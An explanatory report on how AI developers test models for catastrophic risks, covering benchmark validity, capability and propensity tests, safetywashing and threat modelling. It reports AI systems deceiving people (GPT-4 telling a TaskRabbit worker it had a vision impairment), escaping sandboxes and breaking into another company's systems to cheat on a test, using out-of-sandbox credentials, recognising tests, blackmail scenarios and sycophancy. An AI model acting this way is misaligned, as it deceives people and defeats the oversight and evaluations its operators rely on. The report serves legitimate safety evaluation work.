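# Testing AI models for novel and catastrophic risks: why general benchmarks are too crude and how to build a specialised battery

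## What benchmarks measure and what a risk test has to show

AI developers test each new model before they release it, and the best-known results are benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. Benchmarks exist for school mathematics, medical licensing questions, computer programming and other subjects. A high score on any of them does not show whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon, or whether it would disobey its operators' instructions if it had the chance. To answer such questions, developers and outside testers assemble a battery, which is a set of different tests run together to inform the decision on whether to release the model and on what terms.

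### Phenomenon, task and metric

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) divides a benchmark into three parts. The phenomenon is the abstract ability the designers want to measure, the task is what the model has to do, and the metric is the rule that turns its answers into a score. The paper's example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts a final answer as correct only if it agrees with the answer key.

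*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 problems written by people hired for the task. Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week and shares them equally among 16 people. Four times 24 is 96, and 96 divided by 16 is 6, so a model gets the point if its final answer is 6.

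Even here, the score can misrepresent the ability it is meant to measure. Cobbe and colleagues note that some solutions reach the right answer by flawed reasoning, and exact match still counts these as correct. It also gives no credit to a model that sets up the problem correctly but makes a multiplication error. The models in their study miscalculated so often that the researchers trained them to use a calculator.

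Construct validity is the degree to which a score is evidence about what the test is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly. Three of its kinds matter most for risk tests. A test has content validity if its tasks cover all the important aspects of the phenomenon. It has predictive validity if its scores forecast how the model will perform later, outside the test. It has discriminant validity if its scores do not rise and fall with abilities the test is not meant to measure.

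Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and gave examples of how benchmarks fail. The American mathematics competition AIME forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that are easy to handle, and a model's score on it would not predict how well the model copes with larger ones. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the review require a particular output format, which can itself be difficult for a model. A model that gets the format wrong loses points, and on a test for a dangerous ability this makes it look safer than it is.

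Safety tests can also lack predictive validity. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in a November 2026 paper that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations. A model may refuse a harmful request at first but comply after the user rephrases it several times.

### What a model can do and what it tends to do

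*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) sets out the usual framework for testing models for catastrophic risks. It defines extreme risks as those that could cause harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, or a comparable disruption of the social and political order. It divides the tests into dangerous-capability evaluations, which look for abilities that could cause such harm, and alignment evaluations, which look at whether the model is inclined to use its abilities harmfully. Shorter names for these are capability tests, which measure what a model can do when it tries, and propensity tests, which measure what it tends to do when it has the choice.

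Shevlane and colleagues list nine dangerous capabilities, and do not claim that the list is complete:

- cyber-offence: finding weaknesses in computer systems and exploiting them;
- deception, including passing for a human;
- persuasion and manipulation;
- political strategy;
- weapons acquisition, which includes help with building new weapons;
- long-horizon planning, over many dependent steps and in the face of obstacles;
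- AI development, including the ability to make other models more dangerous;
- situational awareness: knowledge of being a model, and the ability to tell training, testing and real use apart;
- self-proliferation: breaking out of the local environment, earning money and running further AI systems with it.

They expect the riskiest cases to combine several of these abilities. A model doesn't need every ability itself, since a user or a hired worker can sometimes supply the missing one.

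Extreme harm depends on both ability and inclination. Even well-resourced terrorist groups that try to cause it often fail, so a model without the relevant abilities adds little to the danger, whatever its tendencies. A model's abilities cause harm only when a person (misuse) or the model itself (misalignment) directs them, so propensity tests have to cover both cases. For misalignment, testers check whether the model pursues goals nobody gave it, seeks power, resists shutdown or colludes with other AI systems. For misuse, they check whether it resists malicious users' attempts to use its dangerous abilities.

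As a rule of thumb, Shevlane and colleagues would treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient to cause extreme harm, *assuming* misuse or misalignment. Capability tests therefore come first. The model's inclinations matter much less if the results are clearly negative. If the results are positive, the developer needs very strong controls against misuse and very strong assurance about the model's behaviour. The assurance is harder to get. For example, a model's written statement that it has no objection to being shut down is weak evidence about what it would do with a real opportunity to prevent it.

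Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports results from both kinds of test for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. In a capability test, the model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities. In a propensity test, Anthropic ran it through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed computing environment), and most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5.

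The bug-finding result deserves more trust than the fall from 39% to 3.1%. A model cannot fake finding a bug, though it may remember one from its training data. It can, however, hold back because it recognises a test. Mythos 5.2 and its sister model said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. It is unclear from the figure alone whether the fall is a real improvement or a result of the model recognising the test.

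### From GPT-4 to current practice

Testing of this kind began with GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, from March 2023, says the company brought in more than 50 outside experts and gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, early access to the model. ARC tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. It connected the model to software that let it run code and delegate work to copies of itself, then gave it tasks such as planning a phishing attack on a particular person or hiding its traces on a server. In one task, the model had to get a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA. The worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot, and the model replied that it had a vision impairment. ARC found GPT-4 "ineffective" at replicating itself. However, ARC could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version, which was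 better at solving problems, so it tested a weaker model than the one OpenAI released.

ARC also tested Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic wrote in *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* (2023) that it could have helped ARC bring out more of the concerning behaviour if it had known more about ARC's approach. By December 2023, ARC's testing team had become a separate organisation, METR. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues described the team's work on "autonomous replication and adaptation" in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023).

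Three years on, the large developers tie their tests to thresholds, which are results fixed in advance that trigger a stated action. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate groups of evaluations for "High" and "Critical" biological capabilities, and further groups for cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. According to the verdicts quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both versions of the model reach Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, and the stronger version, Astra, also reaches High in AI self-improvement. Anthropic publishes a written argument alongside its test results. In its *Risk Report* (2026), the case about misaligned models rests on eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

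Outside testers still have little time to work. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, got four business days with OpenAI's Astra before its public release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. An independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more, according to a standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted.

### What makes a risk novel

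For a tester, a risk is novel when the usual ways of checking a test are missing. This involves four difficulties, and a given risk may have only some of them.

Testers have no record of catastrophes caused with the help of AI from which to learn which scores indicate danger. Car engineers, by contrast, can compare crash tests with accident records to find out whether good results go with fewer deaths. Testers may also fail to foresee how the harm would come about, and a model's abilities can go unnoticed for a long time. Shevlane and colleagues point out that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that asking it to reason step by step made it perform significantly better.

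Testers also cannot stage the real outcome, because a badly run test of whether a model can spread by itself might end with the model spreading. They therefore use proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that stand in for dangerous ones. For GPT-4, one of OpenAI's outside experts gave the model tools for searching the chemical literature, modifying molecules and placing orders, and asked it to find a purchasable compound similar to a leukaemia drug. OpenAI thought someone could do the same with a dangerous compound. That is a plausible inference, but suppliers may check a dangerous order more carefully. Even in the harmless case, one supplier insisted on a university or laboratory address.

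A small test can miss a serious problem because the event may be rare. If a model does something disastrous once in 10,000 uses, a test of 100 runs has about a 1% chance of catching it, while a million uses after release would produce it about 100 times.

A model may behave differently during a test if it has evaluation awareness, the ability to tell that it is being tested. OpenAI reported more signs of this in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor. Dan Selsam, a researcher at the company, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where models believe that no one is watching. Alex Mallen of the non-profit Redwood Research is less pessimistic about what tests can still show. He told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks for the sake of some very long-term goal, though he also finds it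 very difficult to apply results beyond the specific settings of a test.

### The decision and its two errors

A pre-release battery helps a developer decide whether to release a model, release it with safeguards, restrict it to vetted users, or delay it. A developer can combine these options. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents one underlying model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, whose safeguards block high-risk requests in cybersecurity and most requests for help with biological research, and pass them to a less capable model. Mythos has looser safeguards in those fields, and organisations have to apply for access. Shevlane and colleagues warn that if a model is both capable enough and badly aligned, even a small, restricted release could be an extreme risk, which leaves delay as the only option.

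The battery can raise a false alarm about a harmless model or falsely reassure the developer about a dangerous one.

False alarms lose the developer money and make the model less useful, but they are visible and the developer can correct them. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the safeguards cautiously and accepted that they would catch some harmless requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. By November, in early testing, Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1.

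False reassurance is harder to notice, because a good result gives nobody a reason to look again. In 2023 Anthropic ran a test of social bias on its models, and some of them scored exactly 0, which was supposed to mean they were unbiased. The staff were pleased until a colleague who had helped develop the test asked whether the models were answering the questions, and it turned out they were not. That mistake did little harm, but the same mistake in a test of whether a model can help with weapons could lead to the release of a dangerous model, and the harm might be irreversible.

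Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *R* the loss from releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, and *A* the loss from restricting a harmless one. Restriction has the lower expected loss when *pR* > (1 − *p*)*A*, or *p* > *A*/(*A* + *R*). If *R* is a thousand times *A*, restriction is better whenever *p* is above about 0.1%. In that case, test results showing only that the model is unlikely to be dangerous do not justify an unrestricted release.

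Nobody knows *p* or *R* precisely, and *A* is not negligible, since the safeguards also hinder medical researchers and people who defend computer networks. Developers can keep a safety margin where the evidence is limited. In its *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It held that judgement "with some uncertainty" and kept Fable 5's biological safeguards for Fable 5.1.

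## Why general capability scores say little about specific dangers

General benchmark scores do not show at what point a model becomes dangerous, which dangerous tasks it can finish, or whether it would attempt them. They may offer some evidence of danger, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, including tests of hazardous knowledge. Developers usually have dozens of these scores for a new model already, so using them would take little extra work.

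### What general benchmarks have in common

Psychologists have long used factor analysis to study human intelligence, and AI researchers now apply it to benchmark scores. They use correlations between tests to look for a small number of underlying abilities, called factors, that together explain most of the differences between models. For example, if models that are good at summarising articles are also good at answering questions about a passage, a single ability may account for both.

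*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks and found three factors. Comprehension explained 33% of the variance (the spread in the models' scores), core language modelling (predicting the next word) 31%, and reasoning 17%. The three are moderately correlated, so a model that is strong in one tends to be strong in the others. The researchers acknowledge that the statistical fit was poor with only 29 models, but a second analysis with a method better suited to small samples also produced three factors.

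Other researchers find a single dominant factor. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, cites Ilić and Gignac's study of 591 models, in which one factor explained about 66% of the variance. In his own analysis of 19 models on five benchmarks, the figure was 90%. A single factor typically explains 40–60% of the variance in human intelligence tests. Krakauer also found that the factor weakened over time. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variance among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models from September 2024 onward, after developers began releasing models specialised in reasoning. The later figure comes from four models, so it is weak evidence of a change.

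Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared 17 benchmarks in pairs. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 that the orders are unrelated. The correlation was only slightly higher for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests (0.79), than for benchmarks in different categories (0.68). The choice of models explains some of this correlation. One of the benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would put models that far apart in the same order.

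In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, general capability explains more of the differences between models than any other dimension, at about half the variance. A second, much smaller dimension is only borderline significant. Models that rank high on it are good at operating software over many steps but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-ranked models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, which explains the title.

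The post offers two explanations for the general factor. Under the "deep" explanation, models may have one underlying ability that improves their performance on everything. Under the "contingent" explanation, developers may be improving many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. If the deep explanation is right, a general score should predict dangerous abilities fairly well. If the contingent one is right, a developer could train a model intensively on planning laboratory work, for example, and make it more dangerous in biology without much change in its general score. The author sees the Claude dimension as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models did not also become exceptional at mathematics.

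Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor is largely a proxy for a model's number of parameters, because larger models do better at nearly everything. If so, a tester may learn little more from a high value than that the model is big.

### Comparing safety tests with general capability

Some benchmarks claim to measure safety, and a developer might hope that they add something to the general scores. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked how far they do. The title is their word for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. The method has four steps:

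1. Collect the scores in a matrix, with a row for each model and a column for each general benchmark. The researchers used 12 benchmarks, with one matrix for 26 chat models and another for 27 base models, which have not had the extra training that turns a model into an assistant.
2. Rescale each column to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that all benchmarks count on the same scale.
3. Find the first principal component, which is the weighted sum of the columns that spreads the models out most. A model's value on it is its capabilities score. Llama-3 70B Instruct scored 4.58, and the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56.
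4. Rank the models by capabilities score, rank them again by their score on a safety benchmark, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

The capabilities score of model *i* is the sum of *w*ⱼ*z*ᵢⱼ over all the benchmarks, where *z*ᵢⱼ is the model's rescaled score on benchmark *j* and *w*ⱼ is that benchmark's weight. The weights maximise the variance of this sum across models, subject to their squares adding up to 1. This makes the score the first principal component of the benchmark results, which explained 70.8% of the variance for chat models and 78.3% for base models.

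The last step uses Spearman's rank correlation. When there are no ties, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*²/(*n*(*n*² − 1)), where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on a safety test. The squared differences sum to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80% in the paper's notation.

Ren and colleagues turned all the safety scores round where necessary so that a higher score meant a safer model. These are some of their results for chat models:

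| Benchmark | What a high score indicates | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---:|
| ETHICS | knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | resisting prompts meant to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
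| WMDP, chemical security | lack of hazardous knowledge | −81.1% |
| WMDP, cybersecurity | lack of hazardous knowledge | −86.0% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | lack of hazardous knowledge | −87.5% |

For comparison, the average correlation between two general benchmarks was 67.5%. MT-Bench, which developers use to measure alignment with human preferences, therefore correlates more strongly with general capability than general benchmarks typically do with one another. A developer could raise its score by training a larger model and report the result as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues estimate that around half of the safety benchmarks have this problem.

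WMDP is a set of questions about knowledge that could help someone make weapons or carry out cyberattacks. The correlation is negative because the researchers reversed the scores, so it means that more capable models know more of the hazardous material. This is the study's best evidence that general scores do carry information about danger. But the models date from 2024 or earlier, and WMDP tests knowledge, which is only part of what an attacker needs.

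In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 17 capability and 39 safety benchmarks. Capability benchmarks with different labels, such as knowledge and reasoning, often agreed as closely as those with the same label. Safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly, so a developer cannot assume that two tests of "refusal" measure the same thing. One version of BBQ, a test of social bias, followed the reasoning benchmarks more closely than it followed the other bias benchmarks. Burnell and colleagues had found the same link to reasoning in 2023. According to Desai and colleagues, this version is often the only bias test that developers report when they release a commercial model.

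In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined four safety benchmarks for AI agents, models that use tools to carry out tasks, on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. One benchmark, R-Judge, gives a model records of agents' actions and asks whether they are unsafe. The correlation between R-Judge scores and MMLU, a broad knowledge test, depended on the scoring rule. It was 0.71 when the researchers averaged accuracy on safe and unsafe records, but 0.16 when they counted only how often a model recognised safe records as safe.

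Correlations from small groups of models can also be misleading. With seven models, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between recognising safe records on R-Judge and refraining from harmful tasks on another benchmark, AgentHarm, which suggested a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02.

### From a ranking to a danger

If general capability correlated closely with hazardous knowledge, general scores would help a developer predict which of two models has more of that knowledge, but not whether either has enough to cause harm. Suppose five models answer 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% of a set of hazardous questions correctly, and their general scores put them in the same order. The rank correlation is 1, because it depends only on the order. It would be 1 whether all five models were dangerous, only the highest-scoring one was, or none were.

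Burden (2024) also points out in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* that a system that scores 80% is probably better than one that scores 50%, but neither may be much good if the test was very easy. To say what a system can do, a tester has to know how difficult the tasks were and what abilities they required. For a dangerous ability, the tester also has to know how much of that ability the harm requires, which no general benchmark includes.

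An average score can also hide a rare ability. Suppose ten of a benchmark's 1,000 questions need a skill that would be useful to an attacker. If a new model gains only that skill, its score rises by at most one percentage point. The developer could easily mistake that rise for noise, because the standard error, a measure of how much a score varies by chance with the selection of questions, is about 1.3 points for a model that answers about 80% of the questions correctly.

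Factor analysis can also miss new abilities. The ADeLe Team, researchers who have developed an alternative to it, points out that factor analysis only finds abilities on which models differ. If nearly every model in the sample has an ability, or nearly every model lacks it, that ability explains almost none of the variance and does not appear as a factor. A dangerous ability that first appears in the newest model will therefore not have influenced a general capability factor calculated from older models.

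General scores are an even poorer guide to what a model is inclined to do. *PropensityBench* (2025) compared models' tendency towards dangerous behaviour with their ratings on LMArena, a widely used measure of general language ability, and found a correlation of only about 0.10 between general ability and safety. Wang and colleagues gave 21 models fictional scenarios in which they could blackmail someone or leak information, and found that models with more general knowledge tended to behave worse (a correlation of −0.44 with safe behaviour). *Safetywashing* found that more capable models were clearly more sycophantic. These studies measured different tendencies in different models, so their results do not contradict one another, but a developer could not have predicted any of the three from a general score.

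A high safety score can also reflect inability rather than restraint. The AgentHarm score is one minus the average share of a harmful task that a model completes, so a model can do well by refusing or by trying and failing. Among the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, the small model Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score, 0.89 out of 1. It was also the worst of the 18 at recognising harmless records on R-Judge, where it labelled 96% of them unsafe. Its high AgentHarm score alone is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse to do harm if it were more capable.

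### Ten steps in a row

Causing serious harm usually takes many steps, while most benchmark questions need only one answer. A small difference per step can become a large difference over a whole project. If a project has *n* steps, each with probability *p* of success, and all of them have to succeed, the probability of overall success is *p*ⁿ. For ten steps:

| Success at each step | Success overall |
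|---:|---:|
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

If a project has ten steps that must all succeed, raising a model's success rate on each step from 90% to 99% turns a project that usually fails into one that usually succeeds. On a benchmark, the same rise looks like a modest gain.

The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that the model has only one attempt at each. Both assumptions can be wrong. If the model can detect its failures and retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, a 90% success rate per attempt becomes 99% per step (1 − 0.1 × 0.1), and the overall rate rises from 35% to 90%. Failures may also have a common cause. In the extreme case, a model that gets the first step right gets all the others right too, so a 90% success rate per step is also 90% overall. The overall rate also depends on the software around the model, which determines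 what tools the model has and how often it can retry.

A model's average success rate across the steps of a project does not determine its chance of completing the project. Suppose a project requires ten steps, and a model has a 99% success rate on nine of them and 5% on the tenth. The average is about 90%, but the chance of completing the project is less than 5%, compared with about 35% if every step had a 90% success rate. Improving only the tenth step, from 5% to 90%, would raise the overall chance to about 82%. A general benchmark might not test anything similar to that step. To find it, a tester has to examine the particular project, including whether a person could do the step instead.

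### Weaknesses in the benchmarks themselves

Many benchmarks are not sound measures of the abilities they name, although the argument so far assumes they are. In the review of 445 benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a correct database query from a request in ordinary language. Another 28.5% used only constructed tasks, such as questions about the beliefs of characters in a fictional conversation. Constructed tasks can be useful for isolating an ability, but their scores are a poor basis for predicting how a model would perform on a real project.

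Bean and colleagues reviewed benchmarks from conference papers published from 2018 to 2024 and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. For the rest, a reader cannot easily tell whether a two-point lead is real or due to chance. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Because the review stops at 2024, newer tests of agents may be better in these respects.

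Benchmarks also become saturated, which means that scores get so close to the maximum that they no longer separate models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) write in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks saturate within years or even months. They expect, for example, that OpenAI's o1 and the more capable o3 would both score nearly perfectly on WinoGrande, an older language test. Krakauer measures how well a benchmark separates models by the standard deviation of scores among models released at around the same time. As it approaches zero, the test stops giving any information about their relative abilities.

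Saturation is a particular problem for risk tests because the differences it hides may be important. Models with success rates of 99% and 99.9% look almost identical on a benchmark. Under the same assumptions as before, but with 100 steps, the first would complete the project 37% of the time and the second 90%. A test on which every model gets nearly full marks cannot reliably tell such models apart unless it has very many questions.

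Errors in the questions and answers can also make scores misleading. If 5% of the answer key is wrong, a model that gets every question right scores 95% and may seem to have room to improve when it has none. On a test of a dangerous ability, a faulty answer key can give false reassurance. Kearns also points out that a model may have memorised the answers during training, which makes it look more capable than it is, and that rewording a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem can change the score considerably even though the problem is the same. Memorised answers can raise a false alarm when the test concerns a dangerous ability.

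The scoring rule itself can be misleading. R-Judge's main metric is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the records a model calls unsafe that really are unsafe) and recall (the share of the unsafe records that it finds). In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that answers "unsafe" every time has a precision of 0.527, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.690. Wang and colleagues found that five of 21 real models scored lower, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A developer who chose between models by F1 alone could therefore prefer one that labels every record unsafe.

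### The case for general scores

General scores have real advantages. The results already exist for most models, so they cost little to use, and combining many benchmarks reduces the effect of a fault in any one of them. Ho and colleagues devised the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts models and benchmarks on a single scale. They assume that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* is

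σ(*α*_b (*C*_m − *D*_b)),

where *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, *α* determines how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If *α* is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73%, and a model two units above scores 88%. The researchers fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which usually takes a few seconds at most. Because models that have never taken the same test can appear on the same scale, the index can continue after individual benchmarks saturate.

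The index also predicts models' time horizons, which are measured separately from the benchmarks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it would take a person, that the model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues found that the index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, explained 75% on its own, and the median for single benchmarks with enough data was 62%. This is good evidence that a combined score captures broad progress, even if some of the agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones.

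A general score is weaker evidence about any specific ability. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot fully describe a model's capabilities, and their method makes some systematic errors. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. The researchers suggest that developers optimise their models for different purposes. A developer that concentrates on programming could likewise build a model that is much better at hacking than one would predict from its general score.

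Developers do use general indices in risk assessments. Anthropic used one for Claude Mythos Preview, which it decided not to make generally available because of the large increase in its capabilities. According to *Overview*, an outside writer's summary of the system card, the company checked whether progress on the index had accelerated, to help judge whether AI was beginning to automate AI research. Progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the date chosen as the start of the change. Anthropic attributed this to advances by human researchers and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold for automated research, though with less confidence than for any earlier model.

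The index was useful here for detecting a change, but it could not show the cause, and the range from 1.86 to 4.3 is wide. For biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic relied on more specific evidence. According to the summary, the company judged the model unable to replace the expertise needed for novel weapons because it was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning and at choosing between hypotheses. A general index is therefore better suited to signalling when deeper tests are needed than to replacing them.

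In *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, Epoch AI examined the same model's hacking ability. It built a separate, more specialised index from about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can turn a software weakness into a working attack, and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in this skill. An index like this keeps the advantage of combining many tests while measuring something much closer to the danger.

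### Rating what each task demands

ADeLe ("AI evaluation with Demand Levels") may be a middle way between one general score and a separate test for every danger. The ADeLe Team chose 18 abilities in advance, including reasoning, attention, comprehension and knowledge of various sciences, instead of deriving factors from differences between models. Experts wrote a scale for each ability, which the team uses to rate how much of that ability a task requires. A model's results on tasks with different ratings then show the level it can handle on each scale.

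These ratings can show whether a benchmark measures what its designers intended. In nine of the 14 benchmarks the team analysed, the abilities the designers claimed to measure did not overlap at all with those the questions measured. The highest overlap among the 14 was 40%, for the science benchmark SciBench. This is a separate reason not to rely on a benchmark's name, though the result depends on the team's choice of abilities and scales.

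The profiles can also predict whether a model will succeed at a particular task. The team scored these predictions by AUROC, the probability that a task the model solved had received a higher predicted chance of success than a task it failed. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The values for 15 models ranged from 0.73 to 0.85 on kinds of task not used to build the profiles, so the predictions were useful but far from certain.

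A risk tester could use the scales to rate a dangerous step without asking a model to carry it out. If the step requires more of some ability than the model has, the model will probably fail. But the tester would still need to know what the step involves, and the published results do not show that the predictions hold for weapons work or long hacking operations. The study tested no models newer than OpenAI's o1 and the distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, and the team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since. The 18 scales also do not cover what a model is inclined to do, but the team wants future versions to include such propensities.

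## Turning a risk into a list of things to measure

Testers can't measure "cyber risk" or "biological risk" directly, so they first write a threat model, which describes a path from a model's abilities or conduct to a specific harm and names the actor and the steps. They then look for the bottleneck, the step that now stops the actor, and design tests to show how much the model would change that step.

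### The harm, the actor and the bottleneck

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 series from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, lists six things to measure:

1. the harmful outcome, and the point at which it becomes feasible;
2. the actor, and the resources and expertise the actor already has;
3. the bottleneck, and how far the model would ease it;
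4. whether the actor could then work faster, on a larger scale, more reliably, less visibly or with less expertise;
5. what people would still have to do themselves, and which physical obstacles would still stand in the way;
6. whether the same ability also helps defenders.

CSIS pictures the path as a ladder leading up to a gate. The gate is the point at which the harm becomes feasible, and the rungs are the skills, money, materials and people the actor needs to reach it. AI can supply some of what the actor lacks. A model may explain how to enrich uranium, but it cannot provide centrifuges or fissile material. A state that already has scientists and factories may gain more from the explanation than an ordinary person, who could do little with it. A tester therefore cannot judge how dangerous a model's ability is without specifying who would use it.

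The actor can also be the model itself, in which case its starting resources are its tools, accounts and network connections. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in a cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. They were looking for information that would help them cheat on the test.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) proposes a profile of human actors with six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, infrastructure, money and time. The paper compares how 12 developers described attackers in their safety policies as of April 2026. Magic, a small developer, imagined a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Microsoft referred to a "low-skilled actor"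 without defining the term, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker.

A tester can't design a test from a vague profile. Zhang's example is the number of attempts. If a model succeeds at a task 3% of the time, an attacker who can make five attempts has a 14% chance of at least one success, and an attacker who gets 100 has a 95% chance. Zhang wants developers to write the profile down before testing, as medical researchers do with their analysis plans. Otherwise, developers could choose the attacker after seeing the results.

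### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

CSIS compares its approach to guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, which looks at marginal risk. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond the tools an actor already has. Even if a model's answer looks alarming, it adds little marginal risk if it repeats instructions anyone can find with a search engine.

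A model can increase risk by making each actor more likely to succeed or by bringing in new actors. If *N* groups attempt a crime each year and each succeeds with probability *p*, the expected number of successes a year is *Np*. Marginal risk is the difference between this number with the model and without it. If the model raises the number of groups from 100 to 300 and each group's chance of success from 1% to 2%, expected successes rise from one a year to six. A trial that compared the same people with and without the model would measure only the rise from 1% to 2%.

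The result also depends on the baseline. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline for help with biological and chemical weapons. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google considers the risk added by its own release to be low if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards.

The moving baseline can hide a large total increase. If each of five successive models raises an attacker's chance of success by 30% over the one before, each developer could truthfully report a modest increase, even though the chance after the fifth is 3.7 times what it was at the start (1.3⁵). *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) warns that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry. OpenAI would also relax its safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous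 model without comparable safeguards, but only if this did not meaningfully increase overall risk. It would have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

A fixed baseline avoids the drift but gets harder to reproduce each year, because ordinary search and office software now include AI. A tester can report both comparisons, using the fixed baseline to show how much AI has changed the danger in total and the current one to show how much this release would add.

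### Ruling a danger out and showing that it is real

For each bottleneck, the tester asks whether the model's help could get this actor past the step that now stops them. The tester can use a rule-out test, which measures an ability the harm requires, so that clear failure is evidence against the danger. They can also use a rule-in test, which resembles the whole harmful task closely enough that success is evidence of real danger.

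To tell which kind a test is, the tester can ask whether the actor could still cause the harm if the model failed. If not, a failure rules out the danger. The tester can then ask whether the actor could cause the harm if the model passed. If the remaining steps are easy for that actor, a pass shows danger. Many tests meet neither condition. For example, a quiz on computer security may cover facts that an attacker could look up, and knowing them isn't enough to break into a network.

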